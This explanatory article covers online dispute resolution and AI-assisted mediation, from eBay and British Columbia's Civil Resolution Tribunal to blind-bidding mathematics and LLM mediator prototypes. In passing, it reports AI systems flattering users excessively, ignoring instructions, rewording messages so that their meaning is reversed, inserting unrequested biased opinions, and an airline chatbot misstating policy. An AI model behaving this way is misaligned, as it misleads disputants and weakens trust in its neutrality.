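# Online dispute resolution and the access-to-justice case for AI-assisted mediation

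## What mediation and online dispute resolution are

Online dispute resolution (ODR) is the use of software and online communication to negotiate, mediate or decide a dispute. It began in the late 1990s with disputes between strangers who had traded on the internet. Courts and tribunals in several countries now use it for unpaid debts, faulty goods and disputes between condominium owners.

Supporters of online dispute resolution see it as a way to widen access to justice, meaning people's practical ability to get a dispute heard, resolved fairly and the result carried out. They mainly want to fix the problem of price. A few hours of a lawyer's or a mediator's time can cost more than a small dispute is worth, so most small disputes never reach either. Software costs very little per extra case. The issue has become more important since 2023 because large language models (LLMs), AI systems that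 are trained on text and can read and write messages in ordinary language, can do some of the talking that previously required a human mediator.

### Who controls the outcome

Suppose a landlord keeps $600 of a tenant's deposit, citing a stained carpet. If they try to settle the dispute themselves by text message, they are negotiating, and there is no deal unless both accept it. In mediation, a neutral third person helps them reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. In adjudication, a judge, tribunal member or arbitrator considers both sides and makes a decision that binds them whether or not they accept it.

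Arbitration is private adjudication. The arbitrator's authority comes from a contract in which the parties promised to accept the decision, so they consent to the process without knowing the result. Consumers often give that consent by clicking through terms of service long before any dispute arises.

Mediators differ in how far they go. A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk, perhaps by asking the tenant why the money matters this month and the landlord what the carpet repair cost, then leaves them to agree on a figure. An evaluative mediator also suggests terms or judges the strength of each case, perhaps by telling the landlord that a tribunal would probably allow half the bill and that $300 looks like a sensible settlement. The tenant can refuse that figure, but a tenant without a lawyer has little to check it against, and a neutral expert's opinion is hard to dismiss. The choice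 between the two styles therefore matters more in small disputes, where people usually have no lawyer.

AI-assisted mediation is mediation in which an AI system does part of the work, whether or not a human mediator is in charge. The term covers both tools that only summarise documents for a human and AI mediators, which talk to the parties themselves and propose steps or terms.

### From eBay to the courts

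In 1999 the auction site eBay took part in a pilot run by Ethan Katsh's group at the University of Massachusetts, in which a human mediator handled complaints from buyers and sellers by email. eBay then handed its disputes to SquareTrade, which used software to try to resolve them before involving a mediator. A buyer filled in a web form, chose the type of problem from a list and ticked the solutions they would accept. The seller did the same. If their choices matched, the dispute ended. If not, they moved to an online negotiation page that limited free text, set deadlines and encouraged them to make offers. Only after that could they ask for a human mediator, for a fee of US$29.95. More than 80% of disputes ended before that point. SquareTrade stopped this work in 2008, and eBay and its payment company PayPal took it over.

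In their 2001 book *Online Dispute Resolution*, Katsh and Janet Rifkin called the software the "fourth party", alongside the two disputants and the neutral third party. In his slides *AI and Online Dispute Resolution*, Colin Rule (2026) says the fourth party's current tasks include intake, payments, scheduling, document management and assisted negotiation. He lists case evaluation, coaching, drafting and automated negotiation as future tasks, though the same slides name products that already evaluate cases.

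ODR's best-known figures come from online shopping. In *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (2020), the National Center for State Courts reported that online retailers had more than 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them resolved without a mediator or judge. These figures cover online retailers in general, though advocates often attribute them to eBay alone. They are counts of closed disputes and don't show how many buyers got what the seller owed them.

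They also come from an unusually favorable setting. Most complaints fell into a few types, such as late delivery or a misleading description. Buyers wanted their money back and sellers wanted good feedback, so both had a reason to respond. The platform had some control over the seller's reputation and, through PayPal, the payment. A court has much less leverage, since someone sued over an old debt gains little from logging in and the court does not hold the money.

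Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts* (2019) estimates that more than 50 county and statewide court systems in the United States had online dispute resolution (ODR) initiatives under way by 2019, after earlier work in Singapore, the Netherlands and Canada. Utah opened its system in September 2018 for small claims of up to US$11,000, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Civil Resolution Tribunal chair Shannon Salter*. In 2023 researchers began to test language models in mediation. Some models reworded angry messages for a human mediator, and others ran the conversation themselves.

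### One claim through the Civil Resolution Tribunal

Canada's pioneer in online dispute resolution is the Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) of British Columbia, which opened in July 2016 with disputes between condominium owners and their associations. Since June 2017 it has handled most of the province's small claims up to $5,000 (all dollar amounts from here on are Canadian), according to the Government of British Columbia's *Small claims court* page. The CRT is a public body that can make binding orders, and it publishes its rules, fees and statistics, so it is a good place to study how an online system handles a small dispute from start to finish.

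In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto. A chatbot on Air Canada's website had indicated that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. Moffatt claimed $880, an example of the scale of these disputes. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) covers only the final stage of the process. A claim of that kind filed today goes through the following steps.

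It starts with the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous online questionnaire. The tool asks simple questions, classifies the problem, offers legal information and letter templates, and produces the right application form. No staff take part, and the tool doesn't need a language model. *Creating New Pathways to Justice Using Simple Artificial Intelligence* (Thompson, 2015) describes such a system for an online tribunal, made up of a store of legal knowledge, a set of if-then rules that works on it, and a questionnaire for users.

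People used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and only a quarter of those sessions led to a claim. In its *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025), the Civil Resolution Tribunal takes this as a sign that many people solved the problem on their own. That may be true, but the tool is anonymous, and the ratio would look the same if people had given up, gone elsewhere or run the questionnaire several times.

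The claimant then files an application. Filing online costs $75 for a claim of up to $3,000, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Fees* schedule, and people on low incomes can ask for a waiver. After an initial review, the tribunal normally mails a notice to the respondent, the other party. Under the *CRT Standard Rules* (2026), a respondent in the province has 14 days to reply, and replying online is free. If the respondent does not reply, the claimant can ask the tribunal to rule in their favour on that basis, which is called a default judgment. Small claims commonly end this way.

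If the respondent does reply, the two sides get a private message page. The software carries their messages and provides a button to press when they have a deal, which is less guidance than SquareTrade's software gave its users. Negotiating is voluntary, and staff do not moderate or monitor the messages, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *What is negotiation?* page.

Mediation proper begins only when a human case manager takes over. The tribunal calls this stage facilitation, though it can include evaluation. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *What is facilitation?* page, the case manager works by phone and email, can talk to each side alone, and may give a neutral, non-binding opinion on the issues. The rules also let case managers review messages between the parties before delivery. A party who refuses to take part risks losing the claim or having a tribunal member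 decide it without them, but no one has to agree to a settlement. If the parties settle, the tribunal can turn their terms into an enforceable order.

If that fails, one side pays $50 and a tribunal member decides. The parties upload evidence and arguments, each with 14 days for the first round and a limit of 20,000 characters per claim. The member sees nothing from the negotiation page and normally works from the documents alone. The Legal Education Foundation described this as the point where the tribunal stops helping people to help themselves and becomes an impartial court.

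Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms also failed, because it had not supplied a copy of them. Moffatt won $812.02, consisting of $650.88 in damages, $125 in fees, and interest.

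The tribunal cannot collect that money. If an order goes unpaid, the winner has to file a copy in court, which may charge a fee, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *How do I enforce my CRT decision and order?* page. The order then has the force of a court judgment, and the winner can use the court's enforcement tools. These include a hearing on what the debtor can afford and the seizure and sale of goods, according to the Provincial Court of B.C.'s *Enforcing small claims orders* page.

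The CRT's software sorts problems at the start and then moves documents and messages. Staff do the persuading, evaluating and deciding, which matters when people cite the tribunal as proof that automated justice works. The 2026 rules address AI as a hazard, with two new bans on citing cases invented by an AI tool and submitting evidence faked by one.

Of the small claims the tribunal closed in the year to March 2025, 47% ended by consent or withdrawal, a category that combines people who reached a deal with people who dropped the matter. Another 23% ended with a tribunal member's final decision after hearing from both sides. The Legal Education Foundation's early account attributed the resolution of as many as 85% of small claims to negotiation or mediation, because only 15% had reached adjudication. That calculation doesn't account for respondents who never answered.

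### Three meanings of access to justice

Moffatt's case also shows why "access to justice" is too vague to measure. It can mean reaching a forum, getting a fair result, or having that result carried out, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

Reaching a forum means that the dispute comes before someone or something able to help resolve it, and that both sides take part. Low-cost online filing clearly helps the person who files. It may do nothing for the respondent, who might not open or understand the letter about the claim. A service that makes claims easier to bring but not easier to answer could leave respondents worse off. Useful evidence is the share of people on each side who take part, and who they are.

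A fair result is harder to assess. One test is how close a settlement comes to what a competent adjudicator would have ordered. Another is whether similar claims get similar results when the weaker party has no lawyer or writes poorly. Satisfaction surveys and settlement rates measure fairness only indirectly, since people who do not know what the law would have given them can be content with a bad deal.

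A result is carried out when the money arrives or the repair gets done. Shopping platforms are much better at this than the public system. PayPal could reverse a payment, whereas someone who wins a CRT order may have to go through a second procedure at another institution, which may not be worth the effort for a claim of a few hundred dollars.

### The main positions

Supporters of automation argue that most low-value disputes now get no help, so an AI mediator should be compared with no help rather than with a skilled human. Critics answer that cheap online systems tend to weaken due process, the procedural protections owed to a party (notice, a chance to be heard, a neutral third party, and review), and that this benefits repeat players such as lenders and platforms, which face the same kind of dispute again and again. Many mediators object that people settle because they trust another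 person who has listened to them, and that software cannot stand in for that person. Others doubt that automation will reduce the human workload, since easier filing brings in more disputes and case managers or judges still have to handle the hard ones. Rule takes a middle view and expects software to absorb the routine work and so "make human attention more valuable, not less".

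## Which parts of mediation can be automated, and how

Rule's forecast that software will absorb the routine work depends on mediation splitting into parts, some more routine than others, and to a large extent it does. Someone has to find out what the dispute is about, prepare each party, carry offers between them, look for trades, step in when the conversation turns hostile and write down the terms. Ordinary programs have handled the exchange of offers since the late 1990s, but automating the conversational work had to wait for LLMs. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes an early prototype of the same name that used GPT-4 to reword a party's angry messages, to draft messages for a human mediator and, as an experiment, to address the parties directly.

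### Diagnosis and intake

The Solution Explorer handles intake without a language model. People wrote all its questions, so the tribunal can check each path before anyone uses it. However, users have to recognise their problem among the options on the screen.

An LLM can base its questions on the user's own account. In one of LLMediator's test disputes, a tenant says she reported a water leak five weeks ago and the landlord says nobody told him. GPT-4 generated questions for the tenant about when and how she had told him, and for the landlord about whether he might have overlooked the message. These are good questions because the case may depend on whether he knew. Nobody had written them in advance, and the prompt only instructed GPT-4 to act as a neutral mediator, stay in that role and guide the two people towards a settlement both could accept. The drawback is that nobody can check the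 questions in advance, and the next tenant with a leak may get different ones.

LLMediator also had no store of legal knowledge. When a man claimed lost wages after a fall outside a neighbour's home, the model suggested that the two of them discuss the local rules on clearing snow, without telling them what those rules required. That doesn't help someone who came because they didn't know their rights. Westermann and colleagues mention older tools that show each party their best alternative to a negotiated agreement, which is what they can expect if the talks fail. A sensible intake system would probably use checked rules for the law and a language model for the follow-up questions.

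### Preparing each party

Many mediators talk to each party alone before the joint session to learn what that party wants and might give up. Busy mediators often skip this step. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive contact with the parties beforehand in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases. Bergen and Kraus built an AI system to fill that gap and tried it on a quarrel between roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests.

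The system is a chain of four modules, each a separate use of GPT-4o with its own instructions. When the user sends a message, a predictor uses the conversation to estimate 11 things about them, such as which issues matter most to them, how they feel and whether they lean towards cooperating or competing, and gives each estimate a confidence score. A dialogue module then uses the estimates to write a reply. This module works through eight phases, which start with building rapport, go on to cover priorities, the other side's point of view and emotions, and end with a closing message.

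A critic checks the reply before the user sees it. The critic can approve the reply or reject it with a reason, and in the revised version it can also attach a warning. The dialogue module then rewrites the message. Many of the critic's rules are mechanical, such as rejecting a message with more than one question mark or more than three sentences. Others take judgement, such as the rule against accepting a vague answer without probing. After the conversation, a summary module turns the transcript into a report on the user's interests and feelings for the human mediator who will run the joint session.

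Bergen and Kraus kept the modules apart because a model that judges its own writing tends to repeat its mistakes. Separate modules are also easier to repair. In their first version, the dialogue module agreed with users far too much. The critic approved its messages because each compliment was harmless on its own, and the fault only showed across a whole conversation. They rewrote the dialogue instructions and tightened the critic's rules, and the flattery fell to about the human level. A check on single messages could likewise pass every message from a mediator that slightly favoured one party throughout.

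Language models also don't always follow their instructions. Bergen and Kraus told the dialogue module to do nothing but ask questions. In their published sample exchange, a user says they don't want to dust or vacuum, and the module advises them to offer another chore in return, which is a sensible suggestion but not a question. Bergen and Kraus also told the module to introduce itself as the user's mediator and to mention that it was an AI only if the user asked. Westermann and colleagues instead wanted clear labels on every message that an AI sent to the parties.

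The system talks to one party and has no information about the other. It can identify that a student cares more about quiet hours than chores, but not that the roommate has the opposite priorities, so it cannot find the trade between them. Bergen and Kraus chose this design deliberately. It copies how human mediators prepare people and lets a service prepare everyone in a dispute at the same time.

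### Exchanging offers by blind bidding

When a dispute is only about an amount of money, software can handle the offers without a language model. In the best-known method, blind bidding, each side gives the software a secret figure and learns only whether they have a deal. Pinsent Masons' *On-line mediator settles $12.5 million dispute* describes how Cybersettle, a New York company, ran it. An insurer's claims handler entered three offers and the claimant's lawyer entered three demands. The software compared the first offer with the first demand, and so on. If an offer was higher than the demand, the case settled at the midpoint.

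Neither side on Cybersettle saw the other's failed bids. This matters because in open haggling both sides are slow to make a generous offer, which becomes the starting point for the next demand. By 2007 Cybersettle had handled more than 160,000 transactions and over US$1 billion in settlements, and had opened its system to claimants without lawyers, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Cybersettle launches new settlement system* (2007). The totals don't show how many transactions ended in a deal.

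Keeping bids secret does not make people bid their true limits, and a simple model shows how many settlements this prevents. Suppose the claimant would accept as little as *c* and the payer would pay as much as *p*. Each limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own. The software settles at the midpoint between the offer and the demand whenever the offer is at least as high as the demand. If both sides bid their true limits, the half of cases in which *p* is above *c* would settle.

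But a claimant who raises the demand a little gains half the increase in every case that still settles, and loses only the cases in which the offer was barely high enough. If payers' offers are spread evenly up to some highest offer *T*, the best demand *d* balances the gain against the loss:

(*T* − *d*) / 2 = *d* − *c*, which gives *d* = 2*c*/3 + *T*/3

The payer faces the same choice in reverse. If the lowest demand is *B*, the best offer *o* satisfies:

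(*o* − *B*) / 2 = *p* − *o*, which gives *o* = 2*p*/3 + *B*/3

The highest offer comes from a payer whose limit is 1, so *T* = 2/3 + *B*/3. The lowest demand comes from a claimant whose limit is 0, so *B* = *T*/3. Together these give *T* = 3/4 and *B* = 1/4. The claimant therefore demands 2*c*/3 + 1/4, the payer offers 2*p*/3 + 1/12, and the offer reaches the demand only when *p* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4.

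Plotting every possible pair of limits as a point in a square with sides of length 1 shows how often that happens. The pairs that could settle fill half the square, but the pairs that do settle fill a smaller triangle with two sides of length 3/4 and an area of 9/32, or about 28% of the square. If limits range from $0 to $1,000, a claimant who would accept $500 demands $583, and a payer who would go up to $700 offers $550. The software reports no deal, although both would have accepted any figure from $500 to $700.

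Chatterjee and Samuelson derived this result in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2000), Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere report that the parties still collect 84% of the total possible gain, because the lost deals are the ones with the least to gain. They also explain why better software cannot close the gap. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when the two sides cannot be sure a deal is possible, no voluntary procedure can capture every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. In this example, no such procedure can capture more than 84% of the possible gain. The proof applies to human mediators and LLMs as well as auctions, if they only pass figures between people who keep their limits secret. A mediator can do better by changing what the parties know, for instance by giving a neutral opinion on what a tribunal would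 award, or by bringing in issues other than money.

The 28% is a benchmark rather than a forecast, because real limits are not spread evenly and most people don't do this arithmetic before they bid. Even in the model, the strategies above are only one of a continuous family of solutions to the split-the-difference auction, as *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) notes.

### Changing the bidding rule

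Cybersettle's patented rule was more generous than the model. In an example from the company's first patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method* (reproduced on Google Patents), a case settles at the midpoint even if the offer is below the demand, as long as the offer is at least 70% of the demand or within US$5,000 of it. An insurer that offered US$70,000 against a demand of US$100,000 could therefore pay US$85,000, and the claimant has agreed in advance to be bound by the result.

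This tolerance doesn't rescue any of the lost deals if both sides understand it. When the rule allows a shortfall of US$5,000, each side can exaggerate by another US$2,500 and arrive at the same deals at the same prices. Tolerance helps only if people bid as though it weren't there, and an insurer with hundreds of cases is more likely to learn to exaggerate than a claimant with one. The rule would be absurd if applied unchanged to small disputes, because a demand for US$4,000 and an offer of nothing are within US$5,000 of each other, so the payer would owe US$2,000.

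A later patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method* (Burchetta and Brofman, 2005), added a "power round" for when the normal rounds failed. It also added automatic messages that encourage a party to bid again without revealing the other side's figure, and a bonus for whoever brought the case to the system.

Smartsettle ONE, a Canadian system, drops the midpoint. Splitting the difference gives away the other side's last secret bid, as Infolaw's *Smart settlement* points out, because a party can double the distance between their own bid and the settlement. It also encourages people to hold back. Thiessen and Holt (2017), in *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE*, who are executives of the company behind it, publish an alternative formula that favours whoever made the smaller last move:

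settlement = (claimant's last move × claimant's bid + insurer's last move × insurer's bid) / (sum of the two moves)

In their example, a claimant secretly drops $7,000, from $55,000 to $48,000, and the insurer rises $14,000, from $40,000 to $54,000. The formula gives $52,000, which is $1,000 above the midpoint and rewards the claimant for making a reasonable bid early. But the formula does not distinguish an early effort from a refusal to move. If the insurer had opened at $50,000 and stayed there, its last move would have been zero, the case would have settled at $48,000, and the insurer would have received the whole overlap.

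Blind bidding can work in an ordinary small claim. The Law Gazette reported on a dispute of about £2,000 over fees for a counselling course. After three months in an English online court, including a failed telephone mediation, the parties settled within an hour of first using Smartsettle ONE, a blind-bidding tool. This is a single case, and the account comes from Graham Ross, the mediator who introduced the tool.

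Hakimov (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, registered an ongoing online experiment in which pairs of people divide 100 points and each has a private amount to fall back on. One group bargains directly, and another uses a one-shot version of the midpoint rule, with the right to reject the result. A third group can revise its bids after a failure. In a fourth, the software estimates each person's fallback from their bid and uses the estimates to propose a compromise. In theory, people should bid differently to protect themselves from this estimation. A July 2026 update to the registration reports that the fourth group's bids did not differ significantly from those under the one-shot rule, but it gives no settlement rates.

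### Searching for trades

With more than one issue on the table, a mediator can look for joint gains, the extra value that both sides get by trading issues they care about differently. Software needs numbers for this. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, use a standard method. Each party divides 100 points among the issues according to how much each one matters, and a deal's value to that party is

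*U* = sum over the issues of (weight × level achieved)

The level runs from 0 for the worst outcome on an issue to 1 for the best. In the scenario, a buyer says an online shop sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both. The buyer gives 57 points to the refund, 16 to removing the seller's review and 14 to keeping their own review up. The average seller gave 38.9 to avoiding a refund, 30.3 to removing the buyer's review and 15.7 to keeping their own up. The remaining points went to apologies, which are left out here to keep the arithmetic short.

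| Outcome | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refund, both reviews stay | 42.5 | 35.2 | 77.7 |
| Partial refund, both reviews removed | 44.5 | 49.8 | 94.3 |
| Full refund, both reviews removed | 73.0 | 30.3 | 103.3 |
| Full refund, only the buyer's review removed | 57.0 | 46.0 | 103.0 |
| Partial refund, only the buyer's review removed | 28.5 | 65.5 | 94.0 |
| No refund, both reviews stay | 14.0 | 54.6 | 68.6 |

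The first two rows show that both sides are better off if both reviews come down, since the buyer's review is worth 30.3 points to the seller and only 14 to the buyer. A mediator can recommend this without favouring either side.

The third row, with a full refund and both reviews removed, has the highest total. Compared with the second row, the seller loses 19.5 points and the buyer gains 28.5. A mediator that maximises the total therefore favours the buyer, because the buyer put more points on the refund. The fourth row has almost the same total, 103.0 against 103.3, but the seller gets 15.7 more points. The total barely reflects that difference, so a program that ranks deals by total needs a separate rule for sharing the gains, and somebody has to choose it. Vertin, in *AI in Mediation*, reports a similar complaint about Family Winner, a negotiation program based on game theory, which critics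 fault for failing to optimise fairness or justice.

The value of walking away matters just as much. Hale and Gratch score a failed negotiation as zero for both sides, which makes almost any deal look like an improvement. But a seller who walks away keeps the money and the review. By the same formula, that outcome is worth 54.6 points to the seller, more than any of the first four deals in the table. Of the 12 possible combinations, only two leave both people better off than the last row: a partial refund with only the buyer's review removed, and no refund with both reviews removed. If the buyer could cheaply take the case to a tribunal or reverse the card payment, the seller's position would be weaker and more deals would be worth accepting. Without information about what each side can do if there is no deal, a trade-finding program is likely to recommend the wrong deals.

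The weights are also unreliable. When Hale and Gratch asked participants for their preferences again after the dispute, the answers correlated only moderately with the earlier ones (0.58). The mediators in the experiment could see both sides' weights, but outside it people would have to reveal them, and a party who expects the software to base trades on them has the same reason to exaggerate as a bidder in a blind auction.

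The average buyer and seller also have little to trade, since both care most about the refund. Hale and Gratch measure the scope for trades on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how differently the two sides spread their points. For the average weights, with apologies included, it comes to about 0.08. It would be much higher with a seller who cared mainly about the review.

Their AI mediator was an LLM that could see the weights and wrote its own suggestions, and they used the formula only to score the results afterwards. This made it more inventive than a program restricted to a menu. In one message it suggested that the buyer apologise briefly, and that the seller remove the review the same day and give a 20% store credit. Store credit was not among the issues, so the formula cannot score it. An optimiser is limited to the listed options but can prove which deal is best among them, while the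 LLM cannot show that a new idea like this one is any good.

### Stepping in when a conversation turns hostile

LLMediator's rewording tool checks each outgoing message against a list of insults. If it finds one, it prompts GPT-4 to make the message less confrontational while keeping its content. The sender sees the new version and can send it, edit it or send the original. Westermann and colleagues considered having an LLM check every message, which would catch politely worded cruelty that a word list misses but can be slow and expensive.

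The reworded messages in Westermann and colleagues' examples are calmer, but they lose content. One tenant writes that the landlord has done nothing about a leak for weeks and must fix it or go to court. In the new version, the tenant gives a gentle reminder and hopes to find a solution "before considering legal action". In another example, someone who is owed US$1,000 tells a friend that their friendship is over, and the model reverses the meaning by proposing to discuss the matter "as friends". Westermann and colleagues thought the model kept the important elements, which seems too generous given these examples. An ultimatum can matter if the case later reaches a tribunal, so the sender must be able to refuse the edit.

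OurFamilyWizard, an app for separated parents, takes a more cautious approach. According to Vertin, its ToneMeter flags passages in a draft that may seem aggressive or humiliating and leaves any rewriting to the parent. A prompt alone can have some effect. Westermann and colleagues cite a Twitter finding that 34% of users prompted to reconsider an offensive reply either changed it or did not send it.

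The harder question for a mediator who talks to both parties is when to speak. Before LLMs, Karl Branting and colleagues trained a model on messages from a court's ODR system to suggest standard replies and to detect conversations that needed a human because they had become heated or gone quiet. LLMediator can address the parties directly, but only when one of them asks. Westermann and colleagues list other possible triggers, such as a period of silence or every tenth message.

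Hale and Gratch divided the job between two models. After each message from the buyer or seller, GPT-5 mini, a small, fast model, rates the need for the mediator to step in from 1 to 10. Its instructions list hostility, deadlock, misunderstanding, unreasonable demands and requests for help as reasons to intervene, and include how recently the mediator last spoke as a factor to consider. If the score is above 7, the larger GPT-5 writes and sends a message. Otherwise the turn passes immediately to the other party.

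Hale and Gratch took the threshold of 7 from an earlier study of recorded disputes, where it led to more interventions in conversations that ended without agreement. A service handling other kinds of disputes would have to find its own threshold. One of the listed reasons, an unreasonable demand, also involves more judgement than it seems to. To recognise such a demand, the small model has to assess what would be reasonable, so a mediator that appears facilitative is already evaluating before it writes anything.

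Other teams separate judging from writing in a similar way. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari et al., 2025) deals with flame wars, the hostile arguments common on online forums. It gives an LLM two separate tasks: assessing how fair and how emotional the exchange is, and writing messages to calm it. In *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li et al., 2026), a planner picks one of 11 strategies at each turn, and a second component writes a message to carry it out. The team collected 972 real cases from published books, trained the system on about four-fifths of them, and then had it practise on simulated disputants, with an AI model grading the result.

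Naming a strategy for each message gives a supervisor something to inspect. The list of strategies also reflects a choice about how to mediate. Wei and colleagues drew most of it from official Chinese manuals for mediators, and it includes combining law with morality, bringing in friends who might help, and telling a young couple that there is no need to settle who was right. A mediator trained in the facilitative style would avoid much of this.

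A message can be biased even when its timing and strategy are well chosen. In LLMediator's main example, John and Jane are arguing over a camera that broke in the post. The human mediator told GPT-4 to ask about the camera's model, value and condition. Its draft included those questions, but they followed a statement to John that part of the responsibility lay in packing the item safely. Nobody had asked for this opinion, which favours the buyer. A mediator can delete the sentence in the drafting mode, but the parties receive it when the system writes to them directly.

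### Drafting the terms

Blind-bidding services prepare the agreement before the parties have agreed on the amount. In Smartsettle ONE, both sides first approve a text that is complete except for one blank, such as "Insurco will pay $____" with a permitted range of $0 to $100,000. The bidding fills in the blank, and the finished document is ready to download. Burchetta and Brofman's patent describes an automatically generated settlement agreement, a release of the claim and the papers to dismiss a lawsuit.

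This works because a sum of money leaves little to interpret. The slider covers only the money, but in Thiessen and Holt's example the claimant, who is arguing over disability benefits, also gives up all past, present and future claims under the policy and promises to keep the terms confidential. Thiessen and Holt admit that the initial text of the agreement is hard to produce by algorithm and that a skilled facilitator may be the best person to draft it, ideally in a face-to-face meeting.

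LLMs can write terms about conduct, but those are harder to make precise. For example, Hale and Gratch's mediator suggested that both sides post "neutral resolution updates" to their reviews. Two angry people could agree to that phrase and later dispute it, because it does not settle what the updates should say, when they are due or who decides whether they are neutral. A careful human drafter would ask those questions before anyone signed. A critic module like the one in Bergen and Kraus's pipeline could include a rule that checks for the same gaps, though they designed theirs to check conversation.

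Burchetta and Brofman's patent also covers payment, a step that the Civil Resolution Tribunal cannot take. Once the bids match, the software starts a bank transfer or credits a card. The payer must have given the platform access to the money before knowing the result. An insurer with a standing contract may well agree to this, but a person sued over an old debt has little reason to and may not have the money.

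## The case for automation: disputes that now get no help

Software can ask the first questions, carry offers and draft terms, and its supporters care most about disputes in which nobody does this now. They argue that millions of people have claims they cannot afford to pursue, or face claims they cannot afford to fight, and that software can handle one more dispute at almost no extra cost. They conclude that even a mediocre AI mediator would leave these people better off, because they would otherwise have no mediator.

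Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, made the best-known version of the argument. He chaired the group whose 2015 report led to England's online court. Legal Futures' *Susskind hits back at online court critics* quotes his evidence to a parliamentary committee, where he called the existing courts a "Rolls Royce system for the very few" and argued for help at "a cost that makes sense relative to the value of any given case". He was defending online courts with human judges, but supporters of AI mediation now use the same reasoning.

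### How much need goes unmet

The most cited figure comes from *The Justice Gap* (2022), which reported that low-income Americans got no legal help, or too little, for 92% of their civil legal problems. The Legal Services Corporation, the largest funder of civil legal aid in the United States, published the report and commissioned the survey of about 5,000 adults behind it.

That figure counts problems rather than people, and it covers only people on low incomes. Markovich (2025), in *Scaling justice*, omits both limits when she writes that 92% of Americans got inadequate help or none. The figure also includes problems that no mediator should handle, such as getting a restraining order against an abuser.

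According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Achieving Civil Justice*, Americans face more than 150 million new civil legal problems a year. As many as 120 million of these, or about 80%, go unaddressed, and only 14% reach a court or hearing body. The federal judge Stephanos Bibas cites surveys in which people did nothing about nearly 30% of their legal needs. The 80% and 30% figures probably differ because the sources count different things as a response. Someone who writes an angry letter, for example, has done something about the problem but has had no legal help. In those cases, software has to work better than what people already do themselves, which is harder than improving on doing nothing.

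Free lawyers cannot fill the gap at anything close to current budgets. In 2026, a single American with an income of up to US$19,950 qualifies for federally funded legal aid, but the offices that provide it turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026). The corporation wants US$2.14 billion, almost four times its present budget, to serve the people now turned away. The White House has instead proposed ending the corporation's grants. Middle-income people make up 52% of American adults and almost certainly get no free lawyer either, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (2026). Bibas argues that the American bar has tried for decades to find more free lawyers, without success.

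The World Justice Project estimates that 1.4 billion people worldwide have unmet civil justice needs. Its larger figure of 5.1 billion, in *The Global Justice Gap*, also counts stateless people, victims of modern slavery and people in very insecure countries, whom a mediation website cannot help. Across the countries the project surveyed, legal problems cost people an average of 1.7% of national output in lost income, ill health and the expense of resolving them.

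These surveys show that many people deal with legal problems without help, but they are weaker evidence that cost is the reason. Of the low-income Americans who had not sought help for a problem, 46% gave cost as a reason. Some of the others may never have thought of the problem as a legal one, and a cheaper service will not reach them unless somebody tells them that it applies.

### When a small claim is worth pursuing

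For people whom price does stop, the reasoning comes down to one line of arithmetic. A claim is worth pursuing only if

chance of success × value > cost

Suppose the tenant whose landlord kept $600 of the deposit has a 60% chance of getting it back, so the claim is worth 0.6 × $600 = $360 on average. If a few hours of professional help cost $500, the tenant would lose $140 on average and would be better off dropping the claim. If the help cost $50, the tenant would gain $310 on average.

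A cost of $50 is realistic for some online services. The Civil Resolution Tribunal charges $125 in fees for a claim of that size, which Moffatt recovered by winning. A claimant who has a 60% chance of winning and expects the same treatment has a 40% chance of losing the $125, so the expected cost is $50.

Claimants who win may also not get paid. Utah's courts issued more than 385,000 debt judgments from 2013 to 2020, and debtors had paid fewer than half of them in full when Pew Charitable Trusts published *Utah Is Using Data to Drive Debt Litigation Reform*. The table shows the smallest claim worth pursuing with a 60% chance of winning, first if the loser always pays and then if the loser pays half the time.

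| Cost of pursuing the claim | Loser always pays | Loser pays half the time |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $833 | $1,667 |
| $125 | $208 | $417 |
| $50 | $83 | $167 |
| $10 | $17 | $33 |

The strongest part of the case for automation is that cutting the cost from $500 to $50 makes every claim between $83 and $833 worth bringing, if losers pay. Small claims are common. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Offers a New Way to Access Local Courts* reports that more than three-quarters of American civil cases are for US$5,200 or less.

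The cost includes the claimant's time as well as fees. If a procedure has no fee but requires two unpaid days off work, a claimant who earns $160 a day loses $320, which is most of the $360. An online service that people can use in the evening removes much of that cost.

Information can also lead people to pursue claims they would otherwise drop, even if fees stay the same. A tenant who wrongly believes the chance of winning is 10% values the claim at $60 and will not pay the tribunal's $75 filing fee. Explaining the rules on deposits could raise that estimate to 60%. Tools such as the Solution Explorer, the tribunal's free questionnaire, can explain those rules without an AI mediator.

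Software costs almost nothing per case only at high volume. Suppose a human mediator costs $450 per dispute, while a platform costs $2 million a year plus $1 per dispute. The platform would cost $2,001 per dispute if it handled 1,000 a year and $21 if it handled 100,000. It becomes cheaper than the mediator at about 4,500 disputes a year. Bridget McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that runs private arbitration and mediation. In Everlaw's *How Technology Can Help Solve the Access to Justice Crisis*, she makes the same point by contrasting generative AI with a "one-to-one human service model".

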